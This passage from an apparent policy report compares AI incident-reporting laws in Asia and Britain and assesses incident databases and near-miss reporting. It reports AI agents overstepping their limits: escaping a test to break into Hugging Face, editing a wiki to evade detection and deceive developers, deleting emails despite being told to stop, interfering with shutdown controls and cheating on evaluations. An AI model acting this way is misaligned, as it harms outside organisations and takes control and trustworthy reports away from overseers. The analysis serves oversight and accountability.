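An older rule, in force since January 2023, requires companies that let users edit faces or voices to prompt those users to inform the person concerned and get their separate consent. The rule clearly covers putting a colleague's face on a naked body, but it may not cover replacing only her clothes, as Grok did. It is also easy to evade, because the company only has to show the prompt and a malicious user can click past it.

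China's reporting duty for AI also centres on content. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, but the two duties have little in common. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to open a channel for users' complaints and to report "illegal content" to the government. Providers must also stop the model from generating such content, for example by training it further. These rules would cover an episode like Grok's antisemitic posts if the posts were illegal, but not the deletion of a database, which involves no illegal content.

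China's newest binding rules cover chatbots that imitate people. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and that keep up an emotional interaction with the user. Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify risks to users' safety and respond with emergency measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

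Just Security notes that the rules exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools. They might therefore not cover a general chatbot like ChatGPT, even if some users treat it as a friend. New York's 2025 law might not cover it either.

China's rules cover bias, though they are better known for censorship. The 2023 measures require generative AI providers to take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health, among other grounds, when they choose training data, design algorithms and run the service. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they probably don't cover an employer that builds a screening model for its own use. The Personal Information Protection Law helps cover such cases. It requires automated decisions to be fair, and lets people demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them and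 refuse one made solely by a machine. Neither law sets a test like the four-fifths guideline, so companies have considerable freedom to decide what counts as fair.

Agents are a newer subject for Chinese regulators. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes three developments from July 2026, on AI ethics, agents and human-like chatbots, and says that earlier regulations gave only limited guidance on all three. The dangers she mentions include stolen credentials, leaks of company data and prompt injection. Most of these involve an attacker, unlike an agent breaking into a company on its own initiative. The chatbot measures are binding, but the legal force of the document on agents is uncertain, so it is safer to treat it as guidance. A voluntary AI safety framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, revised in September 2025, does discuss loss of human control.

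The ethics review measures of 20 March 2026 may matter more for unreleased systems. They require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work, according to Latham & Watkins. Some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need outside expert review. The duty depends on the activity, not on whether a product is on sale, so a committee might have to approve an experiment like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped, though that is separate from reporting what went wrong in it.

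China has a general duty to report cybersecurity incidents, including break-ins. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report larger incidents within four hours in most cases, and within one hour for critical infrastructure. The definition of an incident includes harm from software faults, so a sufficiently damaging deletion by an agent could qualify. When an agent enters someone else's network, the duty probably falls on the organisation that runs that network, as it does in Australia.

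### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purposes are to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen the country's competitiveness, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The second purpose takes up more of the text. The official list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has 17 on the AI industry and ten on ethics and trust. The amendments that came into force in July also mostly concern promoting AI, such as its use in the public sector, according to Shin & Kim's summary, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

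#### Labels

South Korea requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and to label deepfakes so that users can clearly recognise them (ZDNet Korea, *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"*, 2026). These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer services with it, including foreign ones that serve people in the country. Film studios, cartoonists and YouTubers who use AI as a tool count as users, so the duties do not bind them directly (민, 곽 and 조, *‘AI 워터마크’ 사업자에만 의무… 과태료 처분 1년 이상 유예*, 2026).

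The Act would therefore have required xAI to label Grok's images, but not to stop Grok from making them. South Korea bans sexual deepfakes through its criminal law, and since 2024 it has also been a crime there to knowingly possess or watch them.

#### Hiring and other high-impact uses

High-impact AI is AI that may seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The ministry considers whether a system is used in one of ten areas, including energy, healthcare, hiring and lending, and how serious the risk is. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the company responsible must explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, summarise its training data, protect users, arrange human oversight and document all this. It must also "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before putting the AI into a product.

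A vendor of hiring software has therefore had duties in South Korea since January 2026, almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties begin, but the South Korean duties are weaker. A vendor could provide an explanation, a protection plan and a human overseer, and still sell employers software that passes one group far less often than another. The EU's AI Act will require the vendor to test for this gap before release, whereas South Korea only requires the vendor to try to carry out the assessment that might reveal it.

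South Korea's high-impact category may be wider than Europe's high-risk category for other systems. An agent that maintains a power grid's software is high-risk in Europe only if it meets the difficult definition of a safety component, whereas the Korean test depends on the area of use and the seriousness of the risk. But the Korean high-impact duties do not include reporting incidents, so even a blackout caused by the agent would not have to be reported under them.

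Companies can ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact. By September 2026, the ministry had received about ten requests and was revising its guidelines to make the criteria more specific, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The number may be small because most companies are sure whether their systems are high-impact, or because they see no reason to ask while fines are unlikely.

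The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for a company that ignores an order to correct a violation. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines will generally not start before late January 2027. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is also holding back investigations during this time, except in cases of serious social harm such as a death or a human rights violation. A badly biased hiring system might fall under that exception, but an agent that deletes a company's bookings almost certainly would not.

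#### What counts as an incident

The separate safety duties in Article 32 of the Act apply only to AI that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the ministry.

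The ministry drafted a notice in 2026 to define these incidents. Its contents are known from comments by the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Workday. The draft defines a risk as the possibility and potential severity of a violation of someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights. An incident occurs when an AI failure or something similar causes such a violation or seriously harms public safety. The company must report the incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It must then describe its first response within seven days of that report, and explain the cause, the damage and its plans to prevent a repetition within 15 days of the report.

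This definition could cover much more than Europe's. BSA points out that the fundamental rights in South Korea's constitution include equality, privacy, reputation and property. The deletion of PocketOS's data arguably violated its property rights, and the draft, unlike the AI Act, does not require harm to property to be serious. An agent that copied private files from a Korean company could also cause an incident. The definition excludes near misses, because the risk must materialise.

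If Hugging Face were a Korean company and the draft were already in force, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 21 July, four days before the limit under Europe's Code of Practice and two weeks before the limit under SB 53. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. European officials have had trouble finding a similar rule in the AI Act. It is still arguable whether the research model would meet the three conditions, because the draft does not settle whether the duties apply to models or systems, and nobody was offering this model to customers.

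BSA objects that a company cannot tell whether the 24 hours start when it suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has happened or confirms one. This matters because in the July breach OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before it connected its agents with Hugging Face. BSA also criticises a serious flaw in the draft's rule for companies that modify someone else's model. If further training takes the model over the threshold, the company that modified it takes on every duty, including assessing risks from earlier training it knows nothing about, while the original developer may have none.

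BSA's main proposal, to limit the definition of an incident to concrete and severe harm such as death, serious injury or major property damage, is less convincing. It cites the EU and California as models. BSA is right that the draft might produce reports about inaccurate answers, but a definition like California's would also exclude most of what OpenAI's agents did in 2026. The ministry could exclude trivial errors without requiring a death or an injury.

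The notice was still a draft on 24 August, when BSA asked the ministry to wait for a study group that had been reviewing the whole Act since March.

### Japan

Japan's AI promotion law came fully into force in September 2025. It sets up an AI headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national plan. Businesses that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the law contains no penalty for refusing. If AI violates people's rights, the government can study the case and give businesses guidance and advice.

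*Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI), shows the same preference for cooperation. Its first chapter covers strategies, principles and international agreements such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. These may well influence what companies do, but none of them gives a victim or a regulator a rule to enforce.

Japan's AI law can cover all four behaviours, because the government may look into any AI case that violates people's rights, but it forbids none of them, so any prohibition has to come from older laws. Prosecutors can treat a sexual deepfake as obscenity or defamation, although neither offence was written for deepfakes. In hiring, Japanese law prohibits open sex discrimination, but it recognises indirect discrimination only for a short list of practices, such as height or strength requirements. Software that marks down women because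 it learned from past hires would be hard to fit into that list, so a claim like Mobley's would face a much greater obstacle in Japan than in California.

Japan's data protection law requires companies to report deleted data in some cases, including when they lose personal data on more than 1,000 people. Jason Lemkin's deleted database held records on more than 1,200 executives. But data that a company can restore from another copy does not count as lost, so he would not have had to report the deletion once he had restored the data through a rollback. Japan's law on unauthorised access is hard to apply when an agent enters another organisation's systems, because it punishes people who act intentionally.

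An advantage of the Japanese approach is that the government can ask about a model without first deciding whether it was on the market. It could have asked OpenAI about the research model as easily as about GPT-5.6 Sol. The disadvantage is that OpenAI could have given a vague answer, as it did to Congressman Casar, without breaking any enforceable duty.

### India

India's binding AI rules are almost entirely about synthetic media. On 10 February 2026 the government amended its rules for online intermediaries, which include social networks, and the changes took effect ten days later (Bar and Bench, *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content*, 2026). Duties that already applied to other content now also cover "synthetically generated information". Platforms must label it, and DW reports that the labels must be permanent. In China, by contrast, a user can obtain a copy without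 the visible label.

The amendments also require platforms that offer tools for generating media to take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making illegal material, including intimate images of people without their consent. This would have covered Grok on X, and X would have struggled to defend a feature that undressed people in photos at a one-line request. Like the second route in Europe's ban, the requirement applies whether or not the company wanted the images.

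Platforms must remove illegal content within three hours of an official request, down from 36. They must remove intimate images, including altered ones, within two hours of the victim's complaint, compared with 48 hours under the American Take It Down Act.

Fast removal helps victims, because an image can reach thousands of people in an afternoon, but it is much riskier for other content. Under the wider rules, authorities can order the removal of anything illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order, and platforms have only three hours to comply, which leaves little time to question an order. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* adds that platforms must proactively detect unlawful material, which gives them another reason to remove too much.

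These rules do not cover a biased ranking of job applicants, a deleted database or a break-in, because none of them is synthetic media. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are broader but voluntary. They advise against a separate AI law for now, rely on existing statutes, and recommend a national database of AI incidents. Indian law already prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment, but no AI rule requires vendors to check for it.

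India's most useful rule for rogue agents may be its rule on reporting cyber incidents, which has little to do with AI. Since 2022, companies have had to report certain incidents, including unauthorised access to computer systems and data, to the government's emergency response team within six hours of noticing them. The wording does not limit this duty to the victim. If an agent broke into an Indian company's servers and the agent's developer noticed first, the developer would arguably have to report it, which is more than Australian law required of OpenAI. It is unclear how far India could enforce this against a laboratory in San Francisco.

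### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law, and the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not include an AI bill (IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026)). Britain relies instead on existing law in areas such as data protection, product safety, employment and online safety (Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026)).

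Sexual deepfakes are the exception, because Parliament has legislated for them specifically. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister takes credit for banning the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without consent (Narayan, 2026). The offence covers people who make such an image of an adult or ask for one, even if they never share it. It would therefore apply to a man who uses AI at home to undress his neighbour in a photograph, whom the new European ban probably does not cover. The Online Safety Act deals with the platforms.

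Biased hiring comes under the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits indirect discrimination. Narayan confirmed to a UK Parliament committee his department's position that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", and that this includes government departments. A rejected applicant therefore has someone to sue, but most of the responsibility falls on the employer, who may know very little about how the software ranks people. The Act also makes agents liable in some circumstances, so a British claimant could try arguing, as Mobley did against Workday, that the software vendor acted as the employer's agent.

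Britain has kept the GDPR's duty to report personal data breaches, which can apply when personal data is deleted. A company that loses only business records has to rely on its contracts. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorised access but, like the Australian offence, does not cover access that nobody intended.

#### The regulator and the institute

In early August 2026, after the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the Information Commissioner's Office said it was "monitoring developments closely". It had not announced a formal investigation, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*. The office has regular supervisory contact with both companies, but its powers concern personal data. It could pursue an agent's operator if the agent copies personal data from someone else's server, because the operator may be processing that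 data unlawfully. The office would have much less basis for acting if the agent took only code.

The AI Security Institute knows far more about such agents, partly because some of its own agents took unauthorised action in a test that summer. Narayan says it has more than a hundred technical experts, and the government promised another £120 million for work on standards, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. But the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model or explain an incident.

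A House of Commons committee called this arrangement inadequate in November. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps the committee found, including the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and weak controls on training, testing and internal use. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause high-risk tests. It also wants safeguards to apply while developers are still building a system, which would avoid the European argument over whether a research model had been placed on the market. The regulator would be separate from the institute, which seems wise because the institute might otherwise have to investigate its own tests.

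#### Whether to legislate

Ministers have not ruled out a law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that in September the government declined to support a backbench bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was "exploring" narrower measures. A week later, Business Quarter quoted a spokesperson as saying that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

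The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more sceptical in early December. In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he argued that no single country can legislate for work done mainly in the United States and China. He said Britain might lose access to developers' models if it forced them to allow independent testing, and that having rules but "no one to regulate" would be no better than having companies and no rules.

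The government prefers an international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Under its four guardrails, developers would, among other things, be open about risks and "quick to report incidents", and independent experts would be able to check how developers manage those risks.

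Reynolds's objection to compulsory testing is reasonable, because a company might delay a British release rather than give a foreign government its most valuable model. His argument is much weaker against a duty to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic already face reporting duties in the EU and California and have not withdrawn their models from either. Reporting an incident also reveals far less about a model than testing it does. Burnham wants developers everywhere to report incidents quickly, which would require the agreement of other governments, including those of the United States and China. Parliament would not need their agreement to require quick reporting from any company that sells its models in Britain.

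## What the incident records show

The British government, the Australian government and a House of Commons committee all want companies to report more AI incidents. The number of reports this would produce is hard to estimate because existing records range from 30 incidents to more than 19,500.

### Lists of agent incidents

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is one of the smallest collections of AI incidents. According to the South African news site ITWeb, it has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls.

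Manifold, a company that sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which an agent took harmful action that its operator did not intend. The ledger had 59 cases from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. That overstates how long companies kept quiet, because it includes the time before they noticed anything. In the Medicare case, OpenAI gave notice after 83 days, 53 of which had passed before it found the break-in. Legal deadlines usually run from discovery, so the 70 days can't be compared with them directly. The content of the disclosures is more worrying, because companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of the incidents and the exact model and version in 12%.

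The Orca AI Incident Archive, run by another vendor, had 354 records in September 2026. Of these, 70 concern policy, 85 concern research, and only 127 involve confirmed harm, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). The archive classifies 25 records as cases of agents running out of control.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, and companies supplied two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. Anthropic's published reports on its models account for 21 of the 44, though this may only be because Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. The list doesn't show how often agents misbehave, partly because METR picked its own 18 cases for their interest from a much larger number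 in which models had cheated.

### Looking for scheming on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has made the most systematic attempt to count incidents in real use. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems behaving badly. They define scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, but also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned without being covert.

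The search found 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, even if partial or minor. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5, then merged those about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

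The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the rise. But the researchers had no data on how much people used agents. If use also grew fivefold, the agents were behaving no worse than before.

Most of the 698 incidents are also fairly weak evidence. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and 516 scored 5. On a test set of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other, but a convincing fake screenshot could fool both Claude and the reviewers. The only incident to score 8 involved the agent that attacked a volunteer after he rejected its code. Its owner later published the agent's standing instructions, which were not written to produce this behaviour.

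According to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds, reported in August that there were more than 300 incidents in July, nearly double June's number. If the Observatory counts incidents in the same way as Shaffer Shane and his colleagues, July had about as many as the month to mid-March and June had far fewer, which would mean that the monthly number has fluctuated rather than risen steadily.

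### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has tried to give everyone the same vocabulary. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define three main terms:

- An **incident** is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights or legally protected labour and intellectual property rights, or to property, communities or the environment.
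- A **serious incident** leads to a graver form of one of these harms, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights.
- A **hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses are hazards.

These definitions are wider than the Act's in several ways, and wider still than those in California's SB 53. They cover "development", so harm that a system causes before release counts, and it would not matter whether OpenAI's research model was on the market. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, and it need not be serious, so PocketOS's deleted database counts. The definitions also include harm to communities, which is missing from the Act and might cover a vandalised wiki.

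The AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly than the OECD in one respect. Under the Act, any breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights can make an incident serious, whereas the OECD requires the breach itself to be serious.

### How the OECD's monitor counts

The OECD also runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which finds incidents and hazards in the news. It listed about 17,629 of them on 14 September 2026 and about 19,533 by 1 December, an increase of roughly 24 a day.

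The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software does nearly all the work of compiling the monitor. A news service groups articles about the same event. One OpenAI model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A third model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles, and checks whether the event matches an existing entry. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event.

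The OECD monitor's entries on the German wiki show how one incident can be duplicated and misdated. OpenAI's agents edited the wiki from May to July 2026, and the news came out over several weeks that September. The monitor has at least three entries. One dates the edits to spring 2024. Another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, gives May 2023 as their start. A third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, combines the edits with the attack on Hugging Face and describes the wiki as critical infrastructure. The wrong years may come from articles that gave a month but no year. By contrast, the AI Incident Database, which has human editors, lists one incident on its *DSEWiki* page, dated 24 May 2026.

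Duplicate entries can also contradict each other. In October, AI systems found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Within two days, the monitor had three entries about the flaws, two classed as incidents and one as a hazard (OECD list, 22 October).

That list also counts 5,000 job cuts at Barclays and Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres as incidents, though AI infrastructure was the target of the strikes and not their cause. The December list classes a forecast of collapsing asset prices as a hazard. It also combines a real attack on Canadian government networks and a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network into one entry, classed as an incident. The study of scheming on X, which counted 698 incidents, has its own entry as an incident, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*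 (2026).

The monitor is still useful for finding cases and tracking what the press covers. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses it to compare the share of coverage given to each of 14 themes. But the total of 19,533 does not measure how often AI causes harm.

### Sorting 148 incidents

The AI Incident Database is easier to examine closely because its editors publish lists of incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026, many of which had happened earlier, and sorts them into ten groups.

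| Group, in short | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Politics and influence campaigns | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Other false images, stolen likenesses and privacy | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
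| Public authorities, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Atherton warns that these numbers do not measure how often incidents occur. He searched for older cases in Kosovo, for example, and 15 of the 148 concern that small country.

Four of the groups, totalling 76 incidents, consist mostly of misuse, in which people use AI to deceive, harass or defraud others. This is consistent with MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which finds that image, voice and video generators account for about half of reported incidents.

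Only two of the 148 titles describe a developer's test. These are the Hugging Face breach and an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview posted details of a security exploit on public websites. Nearly all the rest concern systems in use. Of the 11 incidents in the agent group, six involve an attacker or criminal and two look like ordinary errors. The other three are cases of rogue behaviour: the two tests, and an OpenClaw agent that tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails while she was telling it to stop. These three make up about 2% of the list, although the press often reports on rogue agents.

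#### How many would meet the AI Act's definition

If all 148 incidents had happened in the EU with the whole AI Act in force, about 17 of them (11%) would have counted as serious incidents on a strict reading.

Nine of these involve a death, a suicide attempt or a life-threatening illness. (A tenth, a deadly American air strike, is not counted because the Act excludes military AI.) The other eight plausibly breach rules that protect fundamental rights. They include two wrongful arrests after facial recognition, a hiring tool that allegedly scored applicants in secret, and layoffs at Meta that allegedly fell disproportionately on people on protected leave.

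A generous count is about 66, or 45%. It adds five cases of lesser or unclear injuries, five of damage to property or computer systems, and all the scams and sexual images, assuming that misuse was foreseeable and the losses serious. This is probably too high, since some of the scams failed. The strict count could also be too high, because it relies on the AI having contributed to the harm, and many of the titles qualify this with "allegedly" or "reportedly".

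An incident can meet the definition without anyone having to report it. Of the 17, four clearly involve a listed high-risk use: the arrests, the hiring tool and the layoffs. Six involve ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have to report them if the model posed systemic risk. The other seven would probably not be reportable under the Act, although other laws might apply, such as those on medical devices. That makes about ten reportable incidents out of 148, none of which involves the three rogue agents.

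#### How many would meet SB 53's

None of the 148 incidents clearly meets California's definition of a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face breach might meet it under the clause on deceiving the developer. Seven others, which link ChatGPT to a death, an injury or a medical emergency, would count only on a very broad reading of "loss of control". The total is therefore between zero and eight, and the lower end is much more likely.

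### Reporting near misses

The case for requiring companies to report near misses is that near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI staff saw cases of forbidden internet access in late May 2026, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report these cases, a regulator could have asked what was wrong with the barrier, and other developers could have checked their own tests.

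Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record of the agent's task and tools, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions for resuming work. Such a record would fill many of the gaps Manifold found.

Supporters of near-miss reporting often point to aviation. The EU requires pilots, controllers and engineers to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety, and it limits the use of those reports for punishment. In the United States, much of the system is voluntary. Wei and Heim count at least eight such programmes run by the Federal Aviation Administration for different groups of staff. They found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer information. The aviation example therefore supports near-miss reporting, but not simply adding near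 misses to a law that punishes companies for what they report.

One objection is that no regulator, least of all the understaffed AI Office, could read tens of thousands of incident reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in the autumn of 2026, according to an Axios report relayed by Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*. Some of these were routine tests.

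Grouping related actions into one report would help considerably. In its July exercise, the UK AI Security Institute identified 19 unauthorised actions, but most came from one agent's sustained activity, so a single report could cover those. The institute also said that 43 of its 122 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. If companies had to publish such totals, regulators could finally calculate incident rates. The law could also require individual reports only when an agent gets past a security barrier or acts on someone else's systems, and allow periodic summaries for other incidents.

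Small developers can fairly object to the cost of keeping protected logs and investigating every alarm, since they may lack the staff. The objection is weak coming from OpenAI or Anthropic, which already investigate these events. Eurasia Review suggests common templates and shared testing facilities to reduce the burden.

A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers or expose a victim's data. That risk is a better reason to limit what companies publish than to limit what they report to regulators. Companies could send the details to a regulator in confidence and publish a summary, much as they already do with some security flaws.

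The most serious objection is that companies might monitor their agents less closely. If a duty to report starts when a company learns of an event, a company that doesn't monitor its agents has nothing to report. Public counts of failures create the same incentive, as METR's list shows, because a developer that publishes its models' failures ends up with the longest record.

A duty to report incidents therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor for them, like the one OpenAI proposed to California in August. Regulators would also have to treat companies that report promptly more leniently than those that fail to look, much as Australia's parliamentary committee recommended. A company could still monitor badly on purpose, and without inspectors who can read its logs, a regulator would have trouble telling a well-behaved model from a poorly monitored one.
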